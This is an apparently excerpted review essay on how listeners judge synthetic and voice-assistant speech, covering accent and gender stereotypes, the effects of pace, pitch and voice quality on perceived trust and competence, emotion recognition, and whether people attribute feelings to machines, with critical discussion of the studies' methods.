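Listeners can agree that a voice sounds honest and still be wrong about the speaker. McAleer and colleagues call the accuracy of first impressions "questionable". In the earlier research they cite, listeners' ratings agreed at best moderately with ratings by the speakers or the speakers' acquaintances, and only for a few traits. One reason is that people behave differently in different situations, so even a correct impression of someone's mood may be a poor guide to their character.

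It is harder to say what an accurate impression of a voice assistant would be, because there is no speaker whose character the voice could reveal. An assistant can be competent in the sense that its answers are usually right, but its voice is poor evidence of that, since a developer can give the same model a different voice. A ChatGPT user who switches voices may feel that she is talking to someone cleverer, even though only the delivery has changed.

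The impressions listeners share must therefore come mainly from the listeners themselves and from the human voices they have heard before. Some probably come from stereotypes about the people who usually speak that way.

### Gender and accent

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people would apply gender stereotypes to a computer when its voice was the only hint of gender. The researchers did not mislead the 40 participants about where the voices came from. In the best-known part of the experiment, a computer with a male or female voice tutored participants on two topics. They rated the female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers and technology. Participants also applied two other stereotypes that the researchers tested.

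Forty people is a small sample, and the result is nearly thirty years old. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou ran a modern version of the experiment with 85 students in California. A "TutorBot" read ten facts on each of the two topics, using commercial voices from Amazon. Students then took a memory test and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability. The voice's gender made no significant difference to any of these, whichever topic the tutor taught.

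The stereotype may have weakened since 1997, or the original effect may have been smaller than it looked. The new experiment doesn't rule out the stereotype, since ratings of competence and helpfulness differed slightly in the same direction as in 1997. Jones and Zellou also cite a 2020 study in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. In Shiramizu and colleagues' second study, the female voices scored 0.38 points lower for competence than the male voices, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, these results suggest the bias is probably real, but fairly small and easy to miss.

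*Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that around 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Critics argued that this would teach people to associate women with taking orders. The main assistants now offer a choice of voices. A "genderless" voice may not solve the problem, because people tend to assign a gender to ambiguous voices, according to research cited in *Alexa, Google, Siri*.

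Accent had a clearer effect in the TutorBot experiment. Half of the students heard American voices and half heard Castilian Spanish ones reading English. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, although both groups remembered the facts about equally well. The ratings suggest that prejudice against an accent carries over to a machine, but some of the difference could be due to poor synthesis, because a synthetic voice made for Spanish may read English less smoothly. The experiment also used only two voices of each kind.

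Another experiment found no accent penalty for synthetic voices. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, recruited 180 people in Britain, with equal numbers of White, Black and South Asian listeners. Among human speakers using their normal tone, all three groups trusted the White speakers most. The synthetic voices had British, Nigerian and Indian accents, and listeners trusted them about equally. The researchers used only one man and one woman for each ethnicity and type of voice, so a single pleasant or unpleasant speaker could have decided the result. Together, the two experiments show that listeners sometimes penalise a synthetic voice for its accent, but not how often.

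### What a machine generates for "competent" and "kind"

Stereotypes can also enter when developers describe in words the voice they want. Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) examined this with ElevenLabs' voice-design tool in *The Sound of Silencing*. They asked for "a voice that sounds" followed by one of ten adjectives. Five concerned status (competent, confident, educated, intelligent and professional) and five concerned social appeal (considerate, friendly, kind, polite and warm). The prompts never mentioned gender, race or nationality. They generated three voices for each adjective and cut the recordings to about a second of neutral speech on a scientific topic.

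Sixty listeners from the United States and Canada each heard ten of the 30 voices and described each speaker's age, gender, race and accent. All 15 status voices sounded male to most listeners, as did 11 of the 15 socially appealing ones. The exceptions were one "friendly" voice and all three "kind" voices. Most listeners took 28 of the 30 speakers to be white, and 27 of the voices sounded mainly American or British. All three "educated" voices and all three "polite" ones sounded British.

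Unlike the tutoring experiments, this one tests what the software produces. Listeners identified the sort of person the system generated when asked for competence, not who sounded competent to them, so a listener with no prejudice could have given the same answers.

The 15 out of 15 result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the system links status with men. Most of the socially appealing voices were male too, and Ross and colleagues had no neutral prompt for comparison, so the tool may produce male voices by default. If the four female voices had been distributed at random, all four would have landed in the same half of the adjectives about one time in ten. The result for "kind" is harder to dismiss, because the chance that any adjective would randomly get three female voices out of three is only about 1 in 100.

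Ross and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The system may have learned to associate some kinds of speaker with praise, or its training data may contain so many voices of white American men that most of its output sounds like them. They also point out that labels such as "professional" can become circular. If people attach the label to certain voices and a company trains its software on those labels, anyone who later asks for a professional voice will get a voice like those.

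The voices the software selects don't match listeners' impressions very well. Shiramizu and colleagues lowered the pitch of 46 voices, which made them sound more dominant but no more competent. A developer who asks for a competent voice and is given a deep male one may get an assistant that mostly sounds more dominant.

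## How do pitch, pace, loudness and voice quality change the impression?

Pace has the clearest effect of the four. Listeners tend to find slow speech less competent, and very fast speech less kind and less trustworthy. Shiramizu and colleagues found that lowering the pitch of a synthetic voice makes it sound more dominant, but researchers disagree about how pitch affects trust. There are fewer studies of loudness and voice quality, and some of their results contradict each other.

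### Slow, brisk and rushed

In *Fifty-four voices from two* (1974), Brown, Strong and Rencher recorded two male college teachers saying "We were away a year ago". A computer rebuilt each recording at three speeds, three average pitches and three amounts of pitch variation, which made 27 versions of each man's voice. The fast versions lasted half as long as the normal ones, and the slow versions one and a half times as long. Thirty-seven judges rated all 54 voices on 15 adjectives, such as intelligent, kind and sincere, and the researchers reduced the ratings to two scores, competence and benevolence. They estimated how much of the variation in each score came from each source.

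| Source of variation | Competence | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 86% | 48% |
| Average pitch | 4% | 1% |
| Pitch variation | 3% | 6% |
| Pace and pitch variation in combination | 2% | 1% |
| Which man was speaking | 1% | 8% |
| Everything else | 4% | 36% |

Slowing a voice always made it sound less competent, and speeding it up always made it sound less benevolent. Sixteen of the 18 slowed voices also sounded somewhat less benevolent. Speeding the voices up did little to make them sound more competent overall, perhaps because the two teachers already sounded so competent that they had little room to improve. In an earlier experiment in the same series, which used nine speeds and six voices that were more varied, voices sounded more competent the faster they were, but most benevolent at intermediate speeds.

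Pace accounted for 86 per cent of the differences in how competent these 54 voices sounded, but that figure doesn't apply to people's voices in general, because the researchers decided how much the voices differed. They chose the most extreme settings that still sounded to them like real people, and warned that an extreme change of pace may be a bigger change to the ear than an extreme change of pitch. If they had varied the speed by only 10 per cent, its share would surely have been much smaller.

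Fifty years later, Yu and Levitan (2024), in *What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?*, ran a similar experiment on neural TTS. They took ten questions from a collection of emotional-support conversations, such as "I am here to listen, how are you feeling?", and had one male and one female Amazon voice say them. Combining three pitches, three speeds and five volumes gave 45 settings for each voice, or 900 clips. Five people from a pool of 210 rated each clip.

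Of the six most trusted settings that Yu and Levitan list, which scored between 4.00 and 4.13 out of 5, four had a medium pace and two were slow. The five least trusted, which scored between 2.90 and 3.14, were all fast. If pace made no difference, the chance of the bottom five out of 90 all being fast would be about 1 in 300. Individual raters agreed only slightly, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the finding describes average ratings.

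Yu and Levitan's "slow" clips averaged about 200 words a minute, which falls between the speeds of Nass and Lee's introverted and extroverted voices. Their medium clips averaged about 245 and their fast ones about 305, so the experiment compared brisk speech with rushed speech and provided little evidence about slow speech.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' experiment comparing human and commercial synthetic voices, in which listeners trusted faster voices more. Trust was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra second spent on a seven-syllable sentence, so slowing from five syllables a second to four would lower it by about 0.2 points. The speakers in that experiment mostly produced between three and a half and five syllables a second. Yu and Levitan's questions have roughly 1.25 syllables per word, so their medium setting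 was about five syllables a second and their fast one more than six. Both sets of results would fit a single curve in which trust rises up to about five syllables a second and falls somewhere beyond that.

Neither experiment is strong enough to establish such a curve. In the British one, one human speaker took 2.7 seconds over the sentences in his normal voice, while everyone else took 2 seconds or less, and he may account for much of the effect. In Yu and Levitan's experiment, raters found the fast clips less natural, and clips that sounded natural tended to sound trustworthy (a correlation of 0.5), so some of the distrust of fast speech could be a reaction to odd-sounding audio. A rushed "How is your life at the moment?" may also be particularly off-putting, whereas listeners would probably accept a train time read out at the same speed.

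### Why studies of pitch disagree

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed the research on pitch and trust and found little agreement. In the eleven studies that tested pitch in human speakers, listeners trusted higher voices more in two and lower voices more in four. Four others found no effect, and in one the effect depended on what the speaker was saying. The ten studies of voice agents look more consistent. Listeners trusted higher voices more in six of them and lower voices more in one, and showed no preference in the other three.

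Most of that consistency disappears on a closer reading. Two of the ten studies measured the pitch of the listener's replies instead of the agent's voice, and another varied the agent's pitch range. Of the other seven, four had results in favour of a higher pitch and three found no effect. Three of those four used recordings of real people, and the fourth raised pitch, pace and volume together. Only two of the studies changed the average pitch of a synthetic voice and nothing else, and neither found an effect on trust. Shiramizu and colleagues' experiment had the same result.

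Different methods can give opposite results even with the same recordings. In McAleer and colleagues' study of "hello", men with higher voices sounded more trustworthy. Another team made a higher and a lower version of each of 33 voices from that study and asked people which version they trusted more. People chose the lower one. The review suggests that rating voices one at a time and choosing between two may produce different answers. The results may also differ because the two versions of each voice varied in little besides pitch, while different men's voices also vary in melody, breathiness and much else.

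The speaker's gender matters as well. Trouvain, Schmidt and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling personality features by changing prosody in synthetic speech*, designed a "competent" delivery for a German synthesiser. It was 30 per cent lower in pitch than the plain version, with a wider pitch range, a faster pace and a louder style of voice. Thirty-six listeners rated on a five-point scale how well each voice fitted the description. The new delivery raised the male voice's competence score from 3.5 to 4.0, but the female voice's score fell from 3.5 to 3.3. With so few listeners, a drop of 0.2 could easily be chance, but the delivery clearly didn't improve the female voice's score as it did the male voice's.

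Listeners may be reacting to a pitch that is unusual for the speaker's apparent sex. Brown and colleagues' male voices sounded less competent when the researchers multiplied their pitch by 1.8, which would raise a man's voice from 110 Hz to 198 Hz, close to a woman's average. Yu and Levitan's low setting took their female voice down to about 131 Hz, and both female settings in their bottom five were low-pitched. The same setting lowered the male voice only from 110 to 103 Hz, about one semitone, so it hardly tested low pitch in men. This explanation fits all three experiments, but none was designed to test it. Stereotypes could also affect these judgments. *Acoustic correlates of perceived personality from Korean utterances* reports that Korean listeners judged men's and women's personalities differently from their speech, in line with local stereotypes.

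Context can change the effect too. In one study in the review, women trusted men with lower voices more when the men said something kind, but trusted those with higher voices more when the words were hostile, perhaps because a high voice sounds less threatening. In another study, a louder, faster and higher-pitched delivery made a virtual barista seem more trustworthy. A similar delivery did not help the virtual human that gave mental-health support in Maxim and colleagues' experiment. Ratings there leaned slightly towards the quieter, slower and lower voice.

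The effect of language is harder to assess. The review includes a Polish study that found a preference for lower voices, a French one that found a preference for higher voices and a Spanish one that found no effect of pitch. Culture could explain these differences, but the studies also used different speakers and methods. The studies of voice agents used a median of two speakers, so one unusual voice could determine a result.

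Testing one cue at a time can mislead because listeners always hear several together, but analysing many at once has problems too. In a statistical model from Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' experiment, each extra hertz of pitch was associated with about 0.02 more points of trust. However, the model estimates the effects of ten acoustic measures from only 54 recordings, and some of those measures rise and fall together. The synthetic British woman's voice was 61 Hz higher than the synthetic British man's, a difference associated with an increase of about 1.2 points. Its harmonic-to-noise ratio was also nearly 7 dB higher, which was associated with a decrease of about 1.0 point. Raising a voice's pitch by 61 Hz would therefore probably add less than 1.2 points of trust.

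A simpler comparison within the experiment is more persuasive. The researchers asked six people to say the sentences normally and then again while trying to sound trustworthy, without telling them how. All six raised their average pitch, by between one and a half and nearly eight semitones, and five spoke faster. Their ratings rose by almost one point out of seven. The speakers no doubt changed other things too, so the higher pitch may not be what raised the ratings, but people seem to know how to sound more trustworthy and to raise their pitch when they do.

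On their default settings, the commercial synthetic voices beat the human speakers' normal delivery and roughly tied with their "trustworthy" delivery. The experiment's abstract says that people who tried to sound trustworthy outdid the synthetic voices, but only the White speakers did.

### The melody of a "hello"

The evidence that pitch movement changes impressions is somewhat stronger than the evidence for average pitch. Brown and colleagues found that cutting the variance of F0 to a fifth made voices sound less competent and less benevolent on average, while increasing it made them sound slightly more benevolent. The effect was small and unreliable for any one voice. Flattening the pitch lowered perceived competence in only 12 of 18 cases, and perceived benevolence in 11.

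In *Personality perception in synthetic versus natural speech*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Korean speakers to rate natural sentences and their synthetic counterparts. Synthetic speech with a wider pitch range seemed more extroverted, open and emotionally stable. In Trouvain and colleagues' experiment with synthetic German speech, the deliveries that generally did better than the plain version also had a wider pitch range, although they differed from it in other ways too. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, however, found that pitch variation made no difference to trust once their model accounted for the other measures.

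A single number for how much a voice varies leaves out the pattern of that variation. In *The sound of trustworthiness*, Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017) reused the men's "hellos" from McAleer's earlier study. They used software to make one average of the eight voices that listeners had trusted most and another of the eight trusted least. They then blended the two averages in different proportions, and exaggerated the difference between them in both directions, to make a series of nine "hellos". Five hundred people rated the series online.

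Average trust ratings rose almost in a straight line along the series, with a correlation of 0.99 between a voice's position and its rating. Nine blends of randomly chosen women's voices showed no clear trend, so blending alone didn't produce the result. The most trusted "hello" started at a high pitch, dipped in the middle and rose strongly at the end, while the least trusted started lower and stayed nearly flat.

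The correlation of 0.99 comes from nine averages, each based on 500 people. If the differences follow a bell curve, the published statistics imply that roughly three in four listeners rated the trusted voices higher on average than the distrusted ones, which is still a large effect for a single word. The blends also differed in features other than melody, and Belin and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment while changing only F0. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond greetings, since a rising finish suits "hello" but could sound strange on "your flight has been cancelled".

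Listeners may also respond less to an expressive delivery when it comes from a machine. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese speakers rated confident and doubtful sentences from eight people and from AI clones of the same people. A confident tone improved the ratings of both. Human voices that scored higher on "expressiveness", a mixture of sounding fast, loud and confident, also had more social appeal, but expressiveness and appeal were unrelated among the clones. The researchers suggest that people treat an AI voice as an outsider and so give it less credit for its delivery. But the clones didn't copy the confident delivery exactly. They were lower in pitch than the people they imitated, and listeners found them less natural, which could be part of the explanation.

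### Volume and vocal effort

Loudness is awkward to study because listeners control it. Someone who finds Alexa too loud turns it down.

Yu and Levitan tried five volume settings, but the loudest and softest differed by only about 8 dB on average. Their ranking gives little support to their conclusion that trusted voices tended to be slightly louder, because three of the six most trusted settings were soft and only two were loud. The loudest setting appeared twice in the bottom five, but both times with fast speech, which alone could explain the low scores.

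Speaking with more effort changes the quality of a voice as well as its volume, so a recording of someone shouting still sounds like shouting when it is played quietly. This effort is the part of loudness that a designer can build into a voice. Scherer found that people who spoke with more effort tended to sound more extroverted, but the effect on warmth is less clear. Trouvain and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which people judged louder speakers to be friendlier and more logical. Kim and colleagues' Korean listeners, however, gave weaker voices higher scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

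### Breathy, tense and rough voices

Breathier voices scored higher on the same three traits in Kim and colleagues' study. The results come from a short conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. A fuller account appeared in the journal *Language and Speech* in December 2025 as *What Determines Personality Impressions of Synthetic and Natural Voices?*

Aylett, Vinciarelli and Wester (2017), in *Speech Synthesis for the Generation of Artificial Personality*, compared tense voices, which sound pressed or strained, with lax ones, which are softer and more relaxed. They used a concatenative system, which built new sentences from recordings of a man and a woman speaking in each manner. Thirty-five native English speakers found the tense versions less agreeable and less extroverted than the lax ones, but more conscientious.

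In both studies, listeners heard softer voices as more agreeable, but the results for conscientiousness differed. Korean listeners heard more of it in breathy voices, while English speakers heard more of it in tense ones. This may be a cultural difference, or "breathy" and "lax" may describe rather different sounds. Two studies with about 30 listeners each aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

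The evidence on roughness and noise is even less consistent. In McAleer and colleagues' study, Scottish listeners trusted a "hello" more when the voice had more noise (a lower harmonic-to-noise ratio). Spanish listeners in Baus and colleagues' study heard the same Scottish voices and preferred the cleaner ones. In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' experiment, noisier voices again seemed more trustworthy. So did voices with less jitter and shimmer, even though jitter and shimmer usually make a voice noisier. The human speakers in that experiment recorded themselves at home with their own microphones, so some of the noise may have come from the room or equipment.

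Developers may do better to match voice quality to the task. Lameris and Ward (2025), in *Creakiness, Breathiness, and Nasality Contribute to the Perceived Suitability of Synthesized Speech*, report that all three qualities affect how suitable a synthetic voice sounds. For example, a little creak might suit a casual aside but be quite wrong for a warning.

### How much the words matter

Aylett and colleagues also tested how far the voice can change the impression a text creates by itself. They wrote or collected 13 short texts. Some described the speaker's working style, and others were pleasant or unpleasant lines from an imagined speed date, including "What a mess this place is." Ten people read the texts, without hearing them, and rated the personality of whoever would write each one. The 35 listeners then rated spoken versions, which used male and female voices, two kinds of synthesis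 and different voice qualities.

The wording mattered far more than the voice. The effect of each factor was measured with a statistic that is close to 0 when the factor explains nearly all the differences in personality scores and 1 when it explains none. The type of text scored 0.008, and how it was presented, including whether people read or heard it, scored 0.457. Changing the voice could make a text's personality seem stronger or weaker, but never changed it into a different one.

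Speech also tended to soften extreme judgements. The unpleasant speaker seemed more open-minded when people heard the lines than when others read them, and a tense voice made that speaker seem more conscientious. Aylett and colleagues suggest that readers imagine a voice to suit the text, and that a real voice gives listeners less freedom to exaggerate.

These results probably overstate how much wording matters in everyday use. Aylett and colleagues chose texts with strong personalities and avoided neutral ones, such as "The light bulbs are three pounds forty", because they thought listeners would struggle to judge a personality from them. Much of what an assistant says is similarly neutral, so the voice may well have more influence there, although this experiment didn't test that. The experiment also used speech synthesis that predates neural TTS, and current systems can change their delivery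 far more.

### The cues compared

The confidence ratings below are judgements about how strong the evidence is for average listeners. A finding gets a higher rating if researchers changed only that cue, used many voices or got the same result more than once.

| Cue | Usual impression | Confidence in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pace | Less competent | Fairly high, though the best evidence is old and used few voices |
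| Very fast pace | Less kind, less trustworthy | Moderate, since some fast clips also sounded unnatural |
| Lower average pitch | More dominant | High for synthetic voices |
| Higher or lower average pitch | No consistent effect on trust | Low for any general rule |
| Pitch unusual for the speaker's apparent sex | Less competent or trustworthy | Low, because no experiment tested it directly |
| Wider pitch variation | More extroverted, slightly kinder | Moderate, with small effects |
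| "Hello" that starts high, dips and rises | More trustworthy | High for men saying this word, unknown for other speech |
| More vocal effort | More extroverted, with mixed results for warmth | Moderate for extroversion, low for warmth |
| Breathy or lax voice | More agreeable | Low to moderate, from two small studies |
| Tense voice | Less agreeable, perhaps more conscientious | Low |
| Rough or noisy voice | Mixed effects on trust | Very low |

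## How do people hear emotion in a machine's voice?

People use the same cues to hear emotion in a synthetic voice as in a human one, and they usually identify the emotion correctly. Very few experiments have tested whether they also believe the machine feels it.

### The sound of joy, sadness, anger and calm

Much of what psychologists know about vocal emotion comes from recordings of actors saying the same sentence in different moods. The table gives the usual patterns, compared with the speaker's neutral voice.

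| Emotion | Average pitch | Pitch variation | Pace | Loudness | Voice quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Higher | Wider | Faster | Louder | Bright |
| Anger | Higher | Wider | Faster | Much louder | Tense or harsh |
| Sadness | Lower | Narrower | Slower, with more pauses | Quieter | Dull, sometimes breathy |
| Calm | Slightly lower | Narrower | Slower and even | Quieter | Relaxed |

Real speech often breaks these patterns. Sobbing is high and loud, and some people get slower and quieter when they are furious. After decades of research, psychologists still cannot reliably identify an emotion from acoustic measurements.

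Joy and anger have nearly the same pattern of pitch, pace and loudness, as do sadness and calm, which makes them harder to tell apart. Researchers often place emotions on two scales, arousal (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive), and these three cues mostly follow arousal. (In ratings of personality, valence instead means how well-meaning the speaker seems.) To tell a delighted shout from a furious one, listeners need subtler cues, such as tension in the voice or the effect of a smile, which shortens the vocal tract and so raises its resonances.

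Software can make a synthetic voice sound happier by altering the finished audio. A program called DAVID raises the pitch and boosts the higher frequencies, which makes the voice brighter. It works in real time, so it can't change the pace. *Cross-Cultural Comparison of Gradient Emotion Perception* (Gessinger, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which French, English, Swedish and Japanese listeners identified DAVID's emotions more often than chance. In another test it cites, people heard their own voices through DAVID as they spoke, and their moods shifted toward the emotion the program had added.

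Neural TTS copies more of the pattern, because it can reproduce the pace and melody of cheerful speech as well as its pitch.

### How well listeners recognise it

Bruder and colleagues asked 75 Americans to label each of their 32 clips as happy, sad, angry or none of these. Participants chose the intended emotion for 67 per cent of the human clips and 52 per cent of the synthetic ones; guessing would give 25 per cent. The comparison is a bit unfair to the synthetic voices, because a listener who heard tiredness in a "tired" clip and chose "none of these" was marked wrong.

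The gap between human and synthetic voices was smaller with a newer system. Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (2025), played Mandarin sentences such as "The package will arrive today" to 38 people at a Chinese university. Two trained speakers had recorded the sentences in happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral versions, and a neural system called Seed-TTS had generated the same set. Listeners identified 80 per cent of the human emotions and 73 per cent of the synthetic ones. They did nearly as well with synthetic anger and happiness as with the human versions, but worse with sadness (70 per cent for synthetic voices, against 82 for human ones) and fear (61 per cent, against 69).

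Listeners also rated the synthetic emotions as intense as the human ones, but less natural, at about 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.5. Clips with more jitter and shimmer sounded more natural, with correlations above 0.7. Fan and Liu conclude that these small irregularities make a voice more convincing. But human recordings usually have more of them than synthetic speech, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between people and software. A designer would also have to weigh any gain in naturalness against Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' finding that listeners trusted voices with less jitter and shimmer.

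Both experiments used acted emotions and short lists of answers, which made recognising emotion easier than it is in conversation. A frustrated customer seldom sounds like an actor performing anger. Still, the results leave little doubt that listeners can recognise strong emotions in synthetic speech.

### Happy voices get better ratings

An expressed emotion can also change what people think of the voice. Bruder and colleagues' participants rated each clip on seven-point scales for how attractive the voice was and how much they would like to interact with the person. Voices that sounded happy to them scored higher on both, and voices that sounded sad or angry scored lower. This was true of both human and synthetic voices, although sounding angry lowered the ratings of human voices more.

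Synthetic voices scored lower overall than human voices. The researchers' model estimated their scores at 3.45 for attractiveness and 3.49 for willingness to interact, compared with 4.28 and 4.10 for the human voices. The synthetic clips date from December 2022, so the gap may have narrowed since. The experiment also used only four voices of each kind. Participants gave fairly similar ratings when they heard a clip again, but they agreed much less with one another, and they agreed more about a clip's emotion than about its appeal.

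It is less certain that the emotion caused the better ratings. Bruder and colleagues had planned to compare the emotions that the actors and software were meant to express, but they switched to the emotions each participant reported hearing, which predicted the ratings better. Someone who dislikes a voice for another reason may be quicker to call it angry, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers are open about the change and give good reasons for it, but it makes part of the experiment correlational.

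The participants also didn't know for certain whether any of the voices were computer-generated, although three-quarters said afterwards that they had suspected some were. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to emotion in a voice they know is artificial.

### A happier Alexa

Gessinger and colleagues removed that uncertainty by showing a picture of a person or an Amazon Echo speaker with every clip. They recorded 15 neutral sentences, each spoken by a woman and by Alexa, and ran the recordings through DAVID at three levels of happiness (0, 33 and 66 per cent). They recruited 111 German listeners and compared them with 99 Americans from an earlier study by Cohn, Raveh and colleagues. Everyone rated how positive and how excited each clip sounded on scales from 0 to 100.

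The same processing affected the two voices differently. These are the changes from the unaltered clips to the happiest ones, calculated from the published statistical models.

| Rating | Human voice | Alexa |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, Americans | +5.6 | +3.5 |
| Arousal, Germans | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Valence, both groups together | +2.5 | +0.3 |

Listeners heard Alexa get more excited but hardly any happier, perhaps because people are reluctant to hear a machine as happy. A higher, brighter voice is mainly a sign of arousal, so listeners have to judge whether the excitement is pleasant. They may have made that judgment for the woman but not for Alexa.

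A simpler explanation would also fit the results. Alexa's voice started out sounding about two points more positive than the woman's, presumably because Amazon designed it to be pleasant, and raising the pitch of an already cheerful voice may not make it sound more cheerful. The study used only one voice of each kind, so it can't rule this out. All of the changes were also small. DAVID is a crude tool compared with a neural system that can change pace and melody as well, so a current assistant asked to sound delighted might convey the emotion much better.

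### Talking to the bot and overhearing it

In all of these experiments, people listened to isolated sentences. Bruder and colleagues describe another experiment, by Zhu and colleagues (2022), that used conversations with a chatbot speaking in Alexa's voice. People noticed when the researchers made the voice more expressive, but they didn't find the bot more human-like or likeable, or the conversation more engaging.

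People who had not taken part in the conversations did respond to the expressiveness. The more human-like the bot seemed to them, the more they liked it, and this link was strongest when the voice was expressive. Someone in a conversation has to follow what the bot says and think of a reply, which may leave little attention for its tone. If so, experiments with recorded clips will tend to overstate how much an expressive voice affects someone talking with the bot.

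An older and much larger study suggests the opposite. In *A Large-Scale User Study of an Alexa Prize Chatbot* (2019), Cohn, Chen and Yu analysed 5,527 conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot called Gunrock. They had added interjections (such as "Wow!"), fillers (such as "um" and "mhmm"), or both to some of the bot's speech. Either addition improved users' ratings of the conversation, and using both improved them further. Outside listeners also gave higher ratings to conversations with interjections, but not to those with fillers.

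In Zhu's experiment only the outsiders responded to the change, while in the Gunrock study the users responded to more of it. Sample size may be part of the reason, since thousands of conversations can reveal an effect too small for a laboratory study to detect. The additions also differed. "Wow!" is a word as well as a sound, and a user might appreciate the compliment however flatly Alexa delivered it. An "um" may help someone waiting for an answer, because it shows that the bot hasn't stopped working, but it doesn't help someone hearing a recording.

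### Does anyone think the machine feels it?

None of this shows that listeners attribute feelings to the machine. To study whether they do, psychologists distinguish two sides of the minds that people perceive in others. Agency covers making plans and carrying them out, while experience covers sensations and emotions. A user who suspects Alexa of trying to sell her something attributes agency to it, while one who sincerely apologises for hurting its feelings attributes experience.

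People generally credit machines with more agency than experience, the capacity to feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews the research, beginning with a study by Gray and colleagues in which participants rated a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but about the same as a dead person for experience. In a later study, university students rated Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant above an ordinary computer on both dimensions, and below themselves. People therefore seem to attribute a little feeling to assistants that talk, though this comparison can't show whether the voice is the reason.

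Klüber and Onnasch (2022), in *Affect-enhancing speech characteristics*, registered a plan to test whether emotional speech leads people to attribute more experience (the capacity to feel) to a robot without also attributing more agency to it. They wanted to separate the two because people who think a robot has a lot of agency hold it responsible for its mistakes and may reject it, while people who think it can feel may sympathise and forgive it. They planned to combine emotional wording with emotional prosody, so any difference from plain speech could come from either one, since "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible" suggests feeling even on paper.

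*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* cites a 2025 paper by Klüber, Schwaiger and Onnasch for the proposal that prosody can significantly increase the experience people attribute to artificial agents. The 2025 paper is the most relevant work on the question, but it concerns robots, so the result may not apply to a voice with no body.

Another robot experiment, *EmoACT* (2025), suggests that the amount of expression matters. People rated a robot that often expressed emotions higher than one that expressed none on three of the four questions about experience, meaning the capacity to feel. A robot that expressed emotions less often made about the same impression as the unemotional one. People did not rate the more expressive robot as significantly more human-like or likeable. Apparently, people can think a machine has more feeling without liking it more,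 which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

The voice-cloning study of confident and doubtful sentences comes closer to isolating prosody, because the words were the same in both deliveries. Its listeners also rated each voice's emotional richness and vitality, and human voices scored much higher than their AI clones on both. Clones that sounded more confident also seemed richer in emotion, by about half a point out of seven for each standard deviation of confidence. The link was about half as strong for the human voices.

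This evidence is also inconclusive. The analysis used listeners' ratings of how confident each clip sounded, so some of the link may come from people giving clips they liked high marks for everything. Listeners can also call a voice "rich in emotion" without thinking the speaker feels any. The experiment compared confidence with doubt and did not test joy or sadness.

In their second experiment, Fan and Liu kept the sound the same and changed what people believed about it. They played emotional clips to 53 people, telling 26 that the speaker was human and 27 that it was an AI. Both groups heard a mixture of human and synthetic recordings drawn from the same eight clips. Those who believed the speaker was human reported about 1.25 points more empathy on a seven-point scale.

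Empathy fell when people thought the speaker was an AI, and trust fell by nearly as much. People may feel less for a speaker they think has no feelings, in which case hearing sadness in a voice is not enough to make them treat the machine as sad. But since trust fell too, the AI label may simply have put them off. Fan and Liu didn't ask people whether they thought the AI felt anything. People may still have felt some empathy for a speaker they thought was an AI, but the ratings don't distinguish a response to a supposed feeling from a response to a sad sound.

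Even asking people directly whether a machine has feelings might not produce a clear answer. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) distinguishes perceiving a mind in a social robot from ascribing one to it. A person could rate Alexa four out of seven for "can feel sadness" because it sounded sad, yet laugh if asked whether it was really suffering.

There is little evidence on whether an expressive voice makes people believe that a voice assistant has feelings. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they changed only the prosody of a voice-only assistant, told people it was a machine, and then asked whether it could feel. Until someone does, the claim is a plausible guess. It matters most for people who have grown attached to an assistant, and they are unlikely to be well represented among volunteers rating short clips.

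### Laughs, breaths and hesitations

Current speech models can also produce sounds that aren't words, such as laughs and hesitations. These sounds might do more than a rise in pitch to make listeners think the speaker feels something, because people can put on a cheerful tone for work, but a laugh seems to come from being amused and a sharp breath from being startled. A hesitation suggests that the speaker is thinking or is reluctant to answer. A model that makes these sounds may be reproducing patterns from its training data without having anything like amusement or reluctance.

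Almost nothing is known about whether users draw those conclusions. The Gunrock study is the best evidence on fillers, but Cohn and her co-authors asked about the quality of the conversation, not about the bot's feelings. They had also added the word "um" to a script for a 2019 TTS voice, whereas a current model can stretch the sound, trail off and restart the sentence. That might seem more human, or it might just waste the user's time.

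Laughter has had even less attention from this angle. In *Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions*, Perkins Booker, Cohn and Zellou recorded 76 people in conversations of about ten minutes with Alexa chatbots. They studied how the users laughed, which tells us something about how people behave with a talking machine but not how they react when the machine laughs back.

Researchers have mostly treated breathing as a nuisance. Bruder and colleagues cut the breaths from the start of their human recordings to match the synthetic ones more closely. This made sense in an experiment on tone of voice, but it removed a sound that newer systems can imitate.

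## Does the impression need a body, or a voice that sounds human?

It needs neither. People form impressions of a voice even when they have nothing to look at and the voice is plainly synthetic. A body or a more human sound can change the impression, but adding a body doesn't always improve it.

### The same words, read and heard

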